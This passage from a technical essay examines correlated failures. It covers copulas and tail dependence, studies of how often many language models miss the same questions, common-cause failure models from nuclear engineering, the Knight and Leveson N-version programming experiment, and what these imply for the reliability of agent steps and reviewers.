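Using phi as $\rho$ is an easy mistake, and it makes joint failures look too rare. With $\rho$ set to 0.56, the model predicts 36 double failures in 1,000 runs instead of the 60 in the table. Phi also depends on how often the steps fail. If $\rho$ stays at 0.83, phi falls from 0.56 when each step fails 10% of the time to 0.42 at 1% and 0.23 at 0.01%, although the copula is the same throughout. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* lists this among the defects of the ordinary correlation coefficient, which generally changes when the separate distributions change, even if the copula does not.

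### Tail dependence

The same calculation exposes a weakness of the Gaussian copula. When each step fails 10% of the time, a failure at one step means a 60% chance of failure at the other. When each fails 0.01% of the time, that chance is only 23%, and it continues towards zero as failures become rarer. The coefficients of lower and upper tail dependence describe where such chances end up:

$$\lambda_L = \lim_{q \to 0} \frac{C(q,q)}{q}, \qquad \lambda_U = \lim_{q \to 1} \frac{1 - 2q + C(q,q)}{1-q}.$$

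Lower tail dependence is the limiting chance that one variable is extremely low given that the other is, and upper tail dependence is the same for extremely high values. *Boosting Distributional Copula Regression* (2022) notes that both are zero for the Gaussian copula.

The t copula divides all the Gaussian scores in a run by the same random number. When that number is small, every score in the run becomes more extreme, which creates tail dependence at both ends. The degrees of freedom parameter controls how often this happens, and the t copula approaches the Gaussian as the parameter grows.

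*Copula Analysis of Risk* (2025) gives the formulas for two further families. For two variables they are

$$C_{\text{Clayton}}(u,v) = \left(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\right)^{-1/\theta}, \qquad C_{\text{Gumbel}}(u,v) = \exp\!\left(-\left[(-\ln u)^{\theta} + (-\ln v)^{\theta}\right]^{1/\theta}\right).$$

A larger $\theta$ means stronger dependence in both. The Clayton copula has tail dependence only at the low end, and the Gumbel copula only at the high end. *Generalised Covariances and Correlations* (2023) computes the coefficients for one example of each copula:

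| Copula | Low end (failure) | High end (success) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| t with one degree of freedom | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Clayton | 0.525 | 0 |
| Gumbel | 0 | 0.433 |

The labels in brackets assume that a low score means failure. Financial models often record losses as large positive numbers, and under that convention the Gumbel copula is the one that makes disasters coincide. The t and Clayton copulas are also related. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil consider pairs of t-distributed variables that both lie below a threshold. As the threshold is lowered, the copula of these pairs approaches a limit for which the Clayton copula is a good practical substitute.

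Tail dependence matters most when an evaluator measures dependence on common failures and applies it to rare ones. A Clayton copula fitted to the clustered table has $\theta = 1.31$. When both failure rates drop from 10% to 0.01%, the chance that the second step fails given that the first did drops from 60% to 59% under the Clayton copula, but to 23% under the Gaussian copula. So two models with identical fits to the data can give rates of joint rare failure that differ by a factor of 2.5.

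### From two parts to ten

Adding parts causes a different problem. Suppose a system has ten parts, each failing 10% of the time, and every pair of them produces the clustered table. Here are five joint distributions for which that is true, two of them taken from the earlier explanations of the table:

| Joint distribution | All ten fail | All ten succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each part fails 60% of the time on one task in six, and never on the rest | 0.1% | 83% |
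| Gumbel copula | 1.1% | 78% |
| Clayton copula | 1.8% | 77% |
| Gaussian copula | 2.1% | 76% |
| A shared fault breaks every part in 5.8% of runs | 5.8% | 60% |

The chance that all ten subtasks fail varies by a factor of almost 60 depending on the copula. The choice of copula matters much less for a series task, because the chance that all ten succeed lies between 60% and 83%. That whole range is well above the 35% obtained by assuming independence.

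In this table, tail dependence does not reliably predict the chance that all ten parts fail. The Clayton copula gives a lower chance than the Gaussian, even though only the Clayton has tail dependence. Tail dependence describes increasingly extreme events, whereas the failure rate here is fixed at 10%, and fitting the copulas to pairs of parts already accounts for the Clayton copula's extra dependence. Only the last row's distribution includes runs in which every part is certain to fail. Its co-failure rate would therefore still be 5.8% with a hundred parts, while the rate would fall further under the other four distributions.

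### The record in credit markets

Finance has used the Gaussian copula to model joint failure. David Li applied copulas to borrowers' defaults in 2000, and before the 2008 crisis the one-factor Gaussian version became a standard way to value slices of loan portfolios. The safest slice loses money only if a great many borrowers default, so its value depends on how likely they are to default together, much as the risk of a redundant design depends on how likely its parts are to fail together.

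No single correlation could match the market prices of all the slices. The safest slices needed a higher correlation than the riskier ones, a pattern called the base-correlation smile. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this pattern as an analogy for AI errors. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* had described the underlying weakness in 2001, for financial assets in general. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so under it, very large events appear to occur almost independently. A Gaussian model calibrated on ordinary conditions therefore gives too little weight to mass default. The copula was only one input to the valuations, though, and underestimated default rates would have misled users of any copula.

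### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

Chen's June 2026 study tested whether pairwise correlations between language models predict how often all of them get the same question wrong. It gave the same questions to 67 chat models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models with downloadable weights. Most of the evidence comes from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options. A program compared each model's final answer with the answer key, and the analysis used the 330 problems that every model answered.

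All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. Chen fitted several models to the pairwise data and computed what each would predict:

| Model fitted to the pairs | Predicted co-failure rate |
|---|---:|
| One-factor Gaussian, with phi (0.53) wrongly used as $\rho$ | 0.16% |
| One-factor Gaussian, with the tetrachoric correlation (0.78) | 2.1% |
| Gaussian with a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
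| Clayton | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

The first row shows how much the calibration matters. An earlier version of Chen's analysis found joint failure to be 32 times as common as predicted, mostly because it used phi, which was the wrong correlation. With the right one, the observed rate is about 2.5 times the prediction. A one-factor Gaussian copula reproduces 5.2% only if $\rho$ is 0.89, higher than the measured 0.78, which is the same pattern as in the credit market.

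Giving each pair its own correlation barely helped. The 2,211 fitted correlations were inconsistent with one another, which can happen when each is estimated separately. Chen replaced them with the nearest consistent set, whose average was 0.74, and acknowledges that this may have widened the remaining gap.

Chen's explanation is a block of questions that defeats every model, like the shared fault in the ten-part example. If a share $\pi$ of questions is in the block, and each of $m$ models errs independently at rate $\alpha_0$ on the others, the co-failure rate is

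$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m.$$

Adding models reduces the second term but not the first. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs predicts a rate that falls to zero, so its error should grow with the number of models. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted co-failure rose steadily from 1.0 for pairs, which the fit guarantees, to 2.5 for the full pool. Chen at one point attributes this growth to tail dependence of any kind but later retracts that, and the Clayton result supports the retraction. The fitted Clayton copula has a lower-tail coefficient of 0.69 but predicts only half the observed rate, because its predicted chance that all $m$ models fail also goes to zero as $m$ grows.

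The estimate of the block is based on 17 questions. The 95% interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.4, so some excess over the Gaussian prediction is likely, but its size is uncertain. Impossible questions are also hard to distinguish from very hard ones. If each model independently had a 1% chance of solving a question, all 67 would still fail on it about half the time.

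Errors in the answer key could also cause co-failures, because a wrong key, or a correct answer in a format that the program can't match, counts against every model at once. The best single model scored only 83.6% on these problems, although Chen elsewhere lists MATH-500 among the saturated benchmarks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of number estimation, flagged 5.5% of its items as possible key errors. Removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%, so bad keys were not the main reason that models erred together there. But a few percent of bad items could account for much of a 5.2% co-failure rate, even if they have little effect on an average.

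Chen checked for bad answer keys more carefully in a test on competitive programming, keeping only problems whose own accepted solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems (7.9%), about 3.1 times the one-factor Gaussian prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.2. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 13 of 298. These counts are small, but joint failures exceeded the prediction each time, and bad answer keys probably don't explain the programming result.

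The format of the questions also matters. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, none of 130 questions was missed by all 52 models tested. When Chen removed the answer options and put the questions to 18 models, all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. Five language models judged these answers by majority vote. The figure depended heavily on this grading rule, rising to 24.1% when an answer needed all five judges' approval to count as correct and falling to 3.8% when it needed only one's.

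On multiple-choice tests, a model that doesn't know the answer can guess correctly, and one correct guess is enough to prevent a joint failure. Errors on these tests can still be correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that all 15 models it tested were wrong on only 1.6% of its questions. Yet the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

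### A study in which the Gaussian copula fitted well

In February 2026, Turkmen and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on the Gaussian copula. They wanted to know which models to combine when a user can afford only a few calls per question. In their main test, they turned each of 4,183 medical exam questions into two yes-or-no questions, one proposing the correct answer and one a wrong answer. They put these to 12 models and found an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.55. They then simulated errors from the fitted copula and counted how many models erred at the same time. The simulated counts closely matched the real ones, including how rarely nine or more models were wrong together.

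Their model also implies a limit on what combining can achieve. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$ above one half and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the error rate of the best possible combination approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows. For models that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.55, this is 12.8%. Even an unlimited supply of such models would be wrong on about one question in eight.

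The two papers conflict less than Chen suggests by presenting their conclusions as opposite. On a yes-or-no question, a guessing model has an even chance of being right, so all the models are much less likely to be wrong together. Twelve models is also a small pool, and in Chen's data the Gaussian prediction's error grew with pool size. The papers also concern different events, and a copula model can accurately predict how often most of the ensemble is wrong but poorly predict how often every member is.

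Choosing five models with the selection method gave an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. This result is little evidence for or against the copula, because the method estimates what each model adds by counting answer patterns in the data, without using the fitted copula. A user choosing an ensemble could reasonably rely on the method even if Chen is right. For a safety claim that depends on every check failing at once, Chen's comparison is more relevant than this result.

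### Why pairs cannot settle the question

Both papers fitted their copulas to pairs, and data on pairs cannot determine how often three or more parts fail together. Chen gives an example with 1,000 questions and three models, each wrong on 500 of them. In the first case, no model errs on 250 questions and exactly two err on the other 750. In the second, exactly one errs on 750 questions and all three err on the other 250. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on 250 questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong on none of the questions in the first case and on 25% of them in the second.

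The separate and pairwise failure rates of three parts don't fully determine the probabilities of their eight patterns of success and failure. The probabilities must sum to 1, and the three separate rates and three pairwise rates impose six more conditions, which leaves one number free. For example, we can subtract the same small amount from the probability of each pattern with an even number of failures and add it to each pattern with an odd number. All the separate and pairwise rates stay the same, but the chance that all three parts succeed goes down and the chance that all three fail goes up.

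The earlier three-part example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which each part succeeds 60% of the time and both parts of any pair succeed 46.5% of the time, shows how this affects a reliability figure. Under the one-factor Gaussian copula that matches these rates, all three parts succeed with probability 0.392. Shifting as much probability as possible while keeping the same rates lowers that figure to 0.330 and raises the probability that all three fail from 0.204 to 0.265. Under this second distribution, exactly one part fails in all remaining cases.

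Suppose an evaluator fits the Gaussian copula and repeatedly resamples the data to compute a lower confidence limit for the success rate. The gap between the estimate and this limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs. If the second distribution is the true one, the estimate settles at 0.392 as $n$ grows, which is 0.062 too high. Once the gap is smaller than 0.062, the lower limit is usually above the true rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that whenever a fitted model overstates the success rate in this way, the probability that the limit is below the true rate tends to zero as $n$ grows.

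They also simulated it, with 200 repetitions at each sample size and limits that should have been valid 95% of the time. Only 36% of the limits were valid with 250 runs, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000, and 1% with 2,000. When the data came from a Gaussian copula, 94% to 96% were valid at every sample size, so the resampling itself worked properly. They corrected an earlier version of the paper, which had reported a collapse using Gaussian data, where the theorem doesn't apply.

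The second distribution is a worst case, chosen to put the success rate as far below the Gaussian figure as the pairwise rates allow, and there is no evidence that agents behave like it. If the true success rate were above the Gaussian figure, the limit would be conservative. The theorem shows that neither a narrow interval nor a good fit to pairs is evidence that the copula is right. Recording how often three parts succeed together would expose the error in this example, and linear programming can bound the success rate over every distribution that fits the data.

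### Applying the results to the steps of a run

Chen's study and the one by Turkmen and colleagues both measure many models answering the same question without seeing each other's answers. The steps of an agent's run instead do different jobs in sequence, and each starts from the state that earlier steps left. The 18,000-mission experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues comes closer to this, since it involves a handoff between two agents. Applying Chen's result to an agent's run requires treating the run as the question and its steps as the models, which works only under certain conditions.

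For the steps in question to have a common block, some runs must contain a condition that makes all of them fail, such as a broken tool or a misread instruction that nothing later corrects. If the bug-finding stage fails on one kind of task and the testing stage on another, there is no common block, however hard each kind of task is. The evaluator must also be able to see the later steps fail. Many runs end at the first serious error, so the evaluator can't tell from the data whether the remaining steps would have failed too.

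The analogy is closest for a redundant design, in which several reviewers check the same piece of work much as several models answer the same question. Errors that none of the reviewers can recognise set a minimum rate at which bad work gets through, as they did for voting. The evaluator can't work out that minimum from how often any two reviewers agree, and so has to count the cases that all of them miss.

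For a series task with fixed step failure rates, a shared block of failures instead lowers whole-task risk, as in the common-shock model. Pairwise correlations are the wrong thing to measure here too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows that, from the third step onwards, the risk depends on how a step's success correlates with the event that all the earlier steps succeeded.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the worrying block would be a set of weakly defended targets on which every stage of an attack works. A copula fitted to pairs of stages could understate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, for the same mathematical reason that it understated joint failure in Chen's data. Neither study measured this effect, and its size would depend on the mix of targets.

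## Common-cause failure in nuclear and software engineering

A copula describes how often parts fail together, but not why. Nuclear engineers have studied the reasons since the 1970s, because reactors use redundant safety systems, several of which must fail before an accident becomes severe. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make systems safer by writing several versions of the same program.

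### The Browns Ferry fire and the Reactor Safety Study

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam sealing, and the fire burned for about seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core-cooling systems, which had separate pumps but cables that ran through the same area. Operators used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the core covered with water.

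Multiplying the separate failure rates of those systems would have made the loss of all of them look almost impossible. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government risk assessment led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, came out later that year and tried to allow for such events. Where parts might share a cause, it estimated their joint failure rate as the geometric mean of two bounds. The lower bound was the product of the separate failure rates, which assumes independence, and the upper bound was the smallest of those rates, which joint failure can never exceed. For two systems that each fail 1% of the time, the bounds are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the estimate is 1 in 1,000. No failure data support that figure, and later methods replaced the geometric mean with parameters estimated from experience.

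### Root causes and coupling factors

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides a shared cause into two elements: the root cause, which explains why a part failed, and the coupling factor, which is the property that made several parts vulnerable to that cause. In the Browns Ferry fire, the root cause was the use of a candle near flammable foam, and the coupling factor was the shared cable route. Banning candles would prevent a repeat of that fire, while separating the cables would limit the damage from a fire with any cause.

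Rausand remarks that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Common-cause failures don't have to happen at the same moment. Humidity in a room may ruin its gas detectors one after another over months, and operators discover this only when gas leaks. One definition that Rausand cites excludes cascades, in which the failure of one part makes the next fail. The same distinction applies to an agent's run, where subtasks failing from a common cause differs from one subtask's failure propagating to others.

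When engineers can name a shared cause, they add it to their model as a separate event. For example, two pressure sensors may share a pipe connection that clogs, or a technician may miscalibrate both. The models below cover shared causes that are too numerous or obscure to list.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest of these models dates from 1974, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, who found 20 variants of it. It splits a part's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent component and a common one:

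$$\lambda = \lambda_I + \lambda_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda}.$$

So $\beta$ is the share of a part's failures that come from common causes, and the model assumes that each such cause disables every part. If two channels each fail with probability $p$ when needed, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^2.$$

Suppose each of two identical channels fails on 1% of demands, and common causes account for 10% of those failures ($\beta$ = 10%). *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) gives this share as typical. Common causes then disable both channels on 0.1% of demands, and independent failures coincide on another 0.008%. The total of 0.108% is nearly 11 times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. A third identical channel would reduce the total only to 0.100%, because redundancy cannot bring the failure probability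 below that of the common causes (Jones, 2025).

The second row of the common-shock table for the 20-step task has the same $\beta$ of 10%, but the shared event lowered the chance of at least one failure because that task was in series.

Rausand criticises analysts for usually holding the total failure rate $\lambda$ fixed when they use the formula, because any measure that lowers $\beta$ then raises the calculated independent failure rate. Moving the cables apart, for example, would raise the calculated rate of independent pump failures, even though it doesn't make the pumps wear out faster. The C-factor model avoids this by defining the common-cause failure rate as a fraction of the independent rate, so removing a common cause lowers the total.

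### Failures that disable only some of the parts

A common cause can also disable only two of four channels. The beta-factor model cannot represent such an event, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that it underestimates the reliability of highly redundant systems. Later models account for these partial failures in different ways.

In the binomial failure rate model, shocks hit the system at random. A lethal shock disables all $m$ parts. In a non-lethal shock, each part fails independently with probability $r$, so the chance that exactly $k$ fail is $\binom{m}{k} r^k (1-r)^{m-k}$. With four parts and $r = 0.5$, a non-lethal shock disables exactly two parts 37.5% of the time and all four 6.25% of the time.

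The multiple Greek letter model keeps $\beta$ and adds further conditional probabilities. For three parts it adds only $\gamma$, the chance that a cause shared by at least two parts also affects the third. If each part fails on $p = 1\%$ of demands, with $\beta = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 30\%$, a single cause disables all three on $\beta\gamma p = 0.03\%$ of demands, compared with 0.1% under the beta-factor model.

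The alpha-factor model, which O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe as one of the most widely adopted, starts from counts of events. Its parameter $\alpha_k$ is the share of failure events in which exactly $k$ parts fail. For two parts,

$$\beta = \frac{2\alpha_2}{\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2},$$

because a double event accounts for two failures. If a plant's records contain 95 single failures and 5 double ones, $\alpha_2$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 9.5%. In the usual version, $\alpha_k$ lumps all causes together, but Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, discuss an extension that brings the causes of failure into the parameters.

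### Where the parameters come from

Common-cause failures are rare, so a single plant's records seldom contain enough of them to estimate the parameters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore keeps a national database that analysts use for this purpose. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the event reports that plant operators file, along with equipment failure reports, and classify the common-cause events they find.

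With 5 double failures among 100 events, the 95% interval for $\alpha_2$ runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so $\beta$ could be anywhere from 3% to 20%. Pooling data from several plants narrows the interval but assumes that the other plants resemble the one under study. Estimates can err in either direction, and according to another NRC report, modelling uncertainties may lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

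Designers without failure records can estimate $\beta$ with a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The designer adds up the scores and looks up $\beta$ in a table. Rausand gives ranges of 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers, the part of the system that makes the decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Because $\beta$ is never zero, even a perfect score doesn't allow a designer to claim independence. The method is for hardware, so its table isn't a sound basis for choosing $\beta$ for two language models.

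### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority output. The idea dates from the 1970s. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in it by making extra versions cheap to produce.

The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first rigorous test of this assumption. By then Airbus was using two separately written programs in the wing-flap controls of its A310. Some advocates argued that voting would compensate for less reliable versions, and one had suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

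Knight and Leveson had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

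Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates would give about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independence would give fewer than one, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Programs written far apart also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and the same Californian program failed each time too. The shared mistakes were often subtle. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then caused wrong answers in borderline cases.

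These counts also show that even a small $\beta$ can make joint failures much more common. When one program failed, any other given program failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time on average. That rate is well inside the IEC range for logic solvers, yet it makes joint failure of an average pair about 36 times as common as independence predicts.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate to about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs, but the expected rate would have been 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) stress in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

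### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment for years. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise with inadequate testing, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, they had found very few identical faults.

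In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics should have counted how often programs failed together, rather than how many faults they shared. A voter compares outputs, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles study had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Knight and Leveson also explained that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for programs the students had already tested themselves, and that the finished programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments with published rates. A later NASA study of 20 programs also rejected independence, and Kelly was on its team.

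Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the main question, since their result is statistically overwhelming and a second study confirmed it. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared faults. Knight and Leveson acknowledge in their reply that nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods. They had also claimed less than their critics implied. They rejected independence for one small program and advised against relying on it in critical systems, but they did not say that N-version programming never works.

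### Uneven difficulty makes separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never communicate should be expected to produce programs that fail together. They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write. The difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$ is the share of those programs that fail on it. For a given input, two separately drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

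$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the independence product, and the second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the programs fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. When uneven difficulty produces the clustered table, the variance of difficulty is 0.05, the same as the table's covariance.

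Littlewood and colleagues give a small numerical example. No program fails on 99% of inputs, and the remaining 1% consists of four kinds:

| Share of inputs | Share of programs that fail |
|---:|---:|
| 99% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 60% |
| 0.45% | 70% |
| 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs both fail on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if their failures were independent.

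Majority voting does even worse here. Applying Eckhardt and Lee's formula to the same inputs, a vote of three programs fails on 0.63% of them, slightly more than a single program. As the number of programs grows, the failure rate approaches 0.85%, the share of inputs that defeat more than half of all programs. On those inputs every extra voter makes the wrong outcome more likely. (Eckhardt and Lee count any majority of failing programs as a system failure, even if their wrong outputs differ.)

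Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found an exception. Suppose the two teams must use different methods, A and B, so that the inputs have difficulty $\theta_A(x)$ for one and $\theta_B(x)$ for the other. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If method A fails on 1.5% of attempts at one half of the inputs and 0.5% at the other half, and method B has the opposite pattern, each fails 1% of the time overall. Both fail on 0.0075% of inputs, which is better than the 0.01% expected under independence. Littlewood and Miller call this theoretically possible. To rely on it, an engineer would need evidence that what is hard for one method is easy for the other, and using two different methods is not enough to establish that.

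Such evidence is very hard to collect when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability levels that life-critical systems require. Littlewood and colleagues draw the practical lesson that two versions that each fail with probability 1 in 1,000 don't make a system that fails with probability 1 in a million, so someone has to measure the combined system.

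### Coupling factors in an agent system

The search for similarities carries over directly to agents. These are the main coupling factors between the steps of a run, or between a worker and its reviewer:

| Shared element | A root cause that could affect several parts | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A false belief or weak skill acquired in training | A different model, though it may have learned from similar data |
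| Prompt | An ambiguous or missing requirement | Separate instructions, each based on the user's original request |
| Context | A wrong note or summary that every part reads | A reviewer that sees the files but not the worker's account of them |
| Tools | A corrupted credential or an outdated search index | A second tool with its own data and access |
| Verifier | A faulty test that accepts the same error every time | A different kind of check, such as inspecting the final state |

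Even a reviewer from another company may approve bad work if it received the same mistaken requirement as the agent that did the work. Experiments on language models have measured some of this shared failure, but the list does not show how large $\beta$ is for any of these elements.

To estimate $\beta$ for a worker and a reviewer, an evaluator needs errors the worker actually made and a reliable way to tell which ones the reviewer missed. Planting artificial errors is easier but may make $\beta$ look too low. A reviewer that catches 99% of planted errors might miss many of the worker's real ones because it shares the misunderstanding that produced them. The check on both agents must also be separate from either, as the reference program was for Knight and Leveson. Otherwise it may miss the same errors they do, and those errors will not be counted.

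A precise estimate of $\beta$ also requires many cases. If two reviewers examine the same flawed work, each misses 1% of the errors, and $\beta$ is 10%, they would both miss about 11 in 10,000 cases. A count of 11 is compatible with a $\beta$ anywhere from about 5% to 19%, and with only 1,000 cases the evaluator would expect about one joint miss. The evaluator should also record the cause of each joint miss, since an outage that an engineer fixed last month should not count towards next month's estimate.

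Repeated calls to one model are easier to study than human programmers, and they fit Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions better. Separately sampled calls with a fixed prompt are independent draws, and the difficulty $\theta(x)$ is the model's error rate on question $x$. Littlewood and colleagues considered difficulty practically impossible to estimate for a new project because doing so would require many separately written programs. But an evaluator can ask a language model each question 20 times. If $K$ of $n$ answers to a question are wrong, then $K(K-1)/[n(n-1)]$ is an unbiased estimate of $\theta(x)^2$, and its average over questions estimates how often two calls on the same question both fail.

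### Checking the claims of *The Six Sigma Agent*

*The Six Sigma Agent* shows the risk of skipping this measurement. Its target is 3.4 defects per million actions, the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing. It proposes to reach that target by taking a vote of up to 13 calls to cheap models that are each wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 13 is wrong about once per million actions, which is within the target.

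The paper does consider correlated errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two calls, it gives the error rate of the vote as at most

$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p,$$

where $p$ is the error rate of one call and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of the vote under independence. This is a beta-factor model with $\beta = \rho$. In a share $\rho$ of cases all the calls are right or wrong together, and in the rest they err independently. From this formula the paper derives a maximum tolerable correlation of about 0.99 and concludes that the design is robust to moderate correlation.

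That conclusion is wrong by a factor of about 20,000. With $p = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the second term alone is 0.0005, or 500 defects per million, which is nearly 150 times the target. Setting the formula equal to the target and solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{3.4\times 10^{-6} - P_{\text{ind}}}{p - P_{\text{ind}}},$$

which is about 0.00005 for 13 calls. The paper's expression has $p - 3.4\times 10^{-6}$ in the numerator, which makes it one minus the tolerable correlation. The paper also states its 0.99 for 11 calls, but a vote of 11 has about 5.8 defects per million even with no correlation, so it misses the target before any allowance for dependence.

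Putting the correlations that the paper itself reports into its formula gives these results for 13 calls:

| Source of the calls | Correlation | Defects per million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 4,000 |
| One model, with varied sampling temperature | 0.18 | 9,000 |
| One model, without that variation | 0.42 | 21,000 |

The formula is also not a true upper bound. The pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often a majority errs, for the same reason that pairwise data could not determine the copula. With 13 calls, a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.08, one possible joint distribution has seven calls erring together in 2.3% of cases, which makes the majority wrong almost six times as often as the formula's supposed maximum.

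The paper nevertheless reports 3.4 defects per million from its own evaluation, where the system starts with five calls and adds more only when the vote is contested. That rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's error model, under which at least four of the first five calls would be wrong on about 30 actions per million even if errors were independent. If those wrong answers agree, the vote is not contested and the system adds no calls. The paper assumes that wrong answers usually differ, which would trigger more calls, but agents that share a misunderstanding tend to give the same wrong answer. Its error analysis acknowledges that voting cannot correct errors that all the agents share.

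The voting record also suggests that some actions were harder than others. About 11% of actions had contested votes, while independent errors at a rate of 5% per call would split five calls three to two on only 2.3% of actions. Some of the excess may come from equivalent correct answers that the software counted as different, but contested votes were most common in the paper's most complex task, the analysis of contract clauses.

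Voting still reduces errors at a correlation of 0.08. The formula's 4,000 defects per million is a 0.4% error rate, compared with 5% for one call to the cheap model and the 1% the paper reports for one call to the stronger GPT-4o.

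## Experiments on one agent working through a chain of steps

Knight and Leveson's programs ran separately on the same input, but each step of an agent's run starts from what the earlier steps produced, so an early error may cause later ones. Errors can also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. To tell these two causes apart, experimenters change one thing inside a run, keep the task the same, and count the failures that follow.

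### Planting errors in a model's own history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that pairs each of 100 common words with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and planning needed, so any mistake is a failure to carry out the plan.

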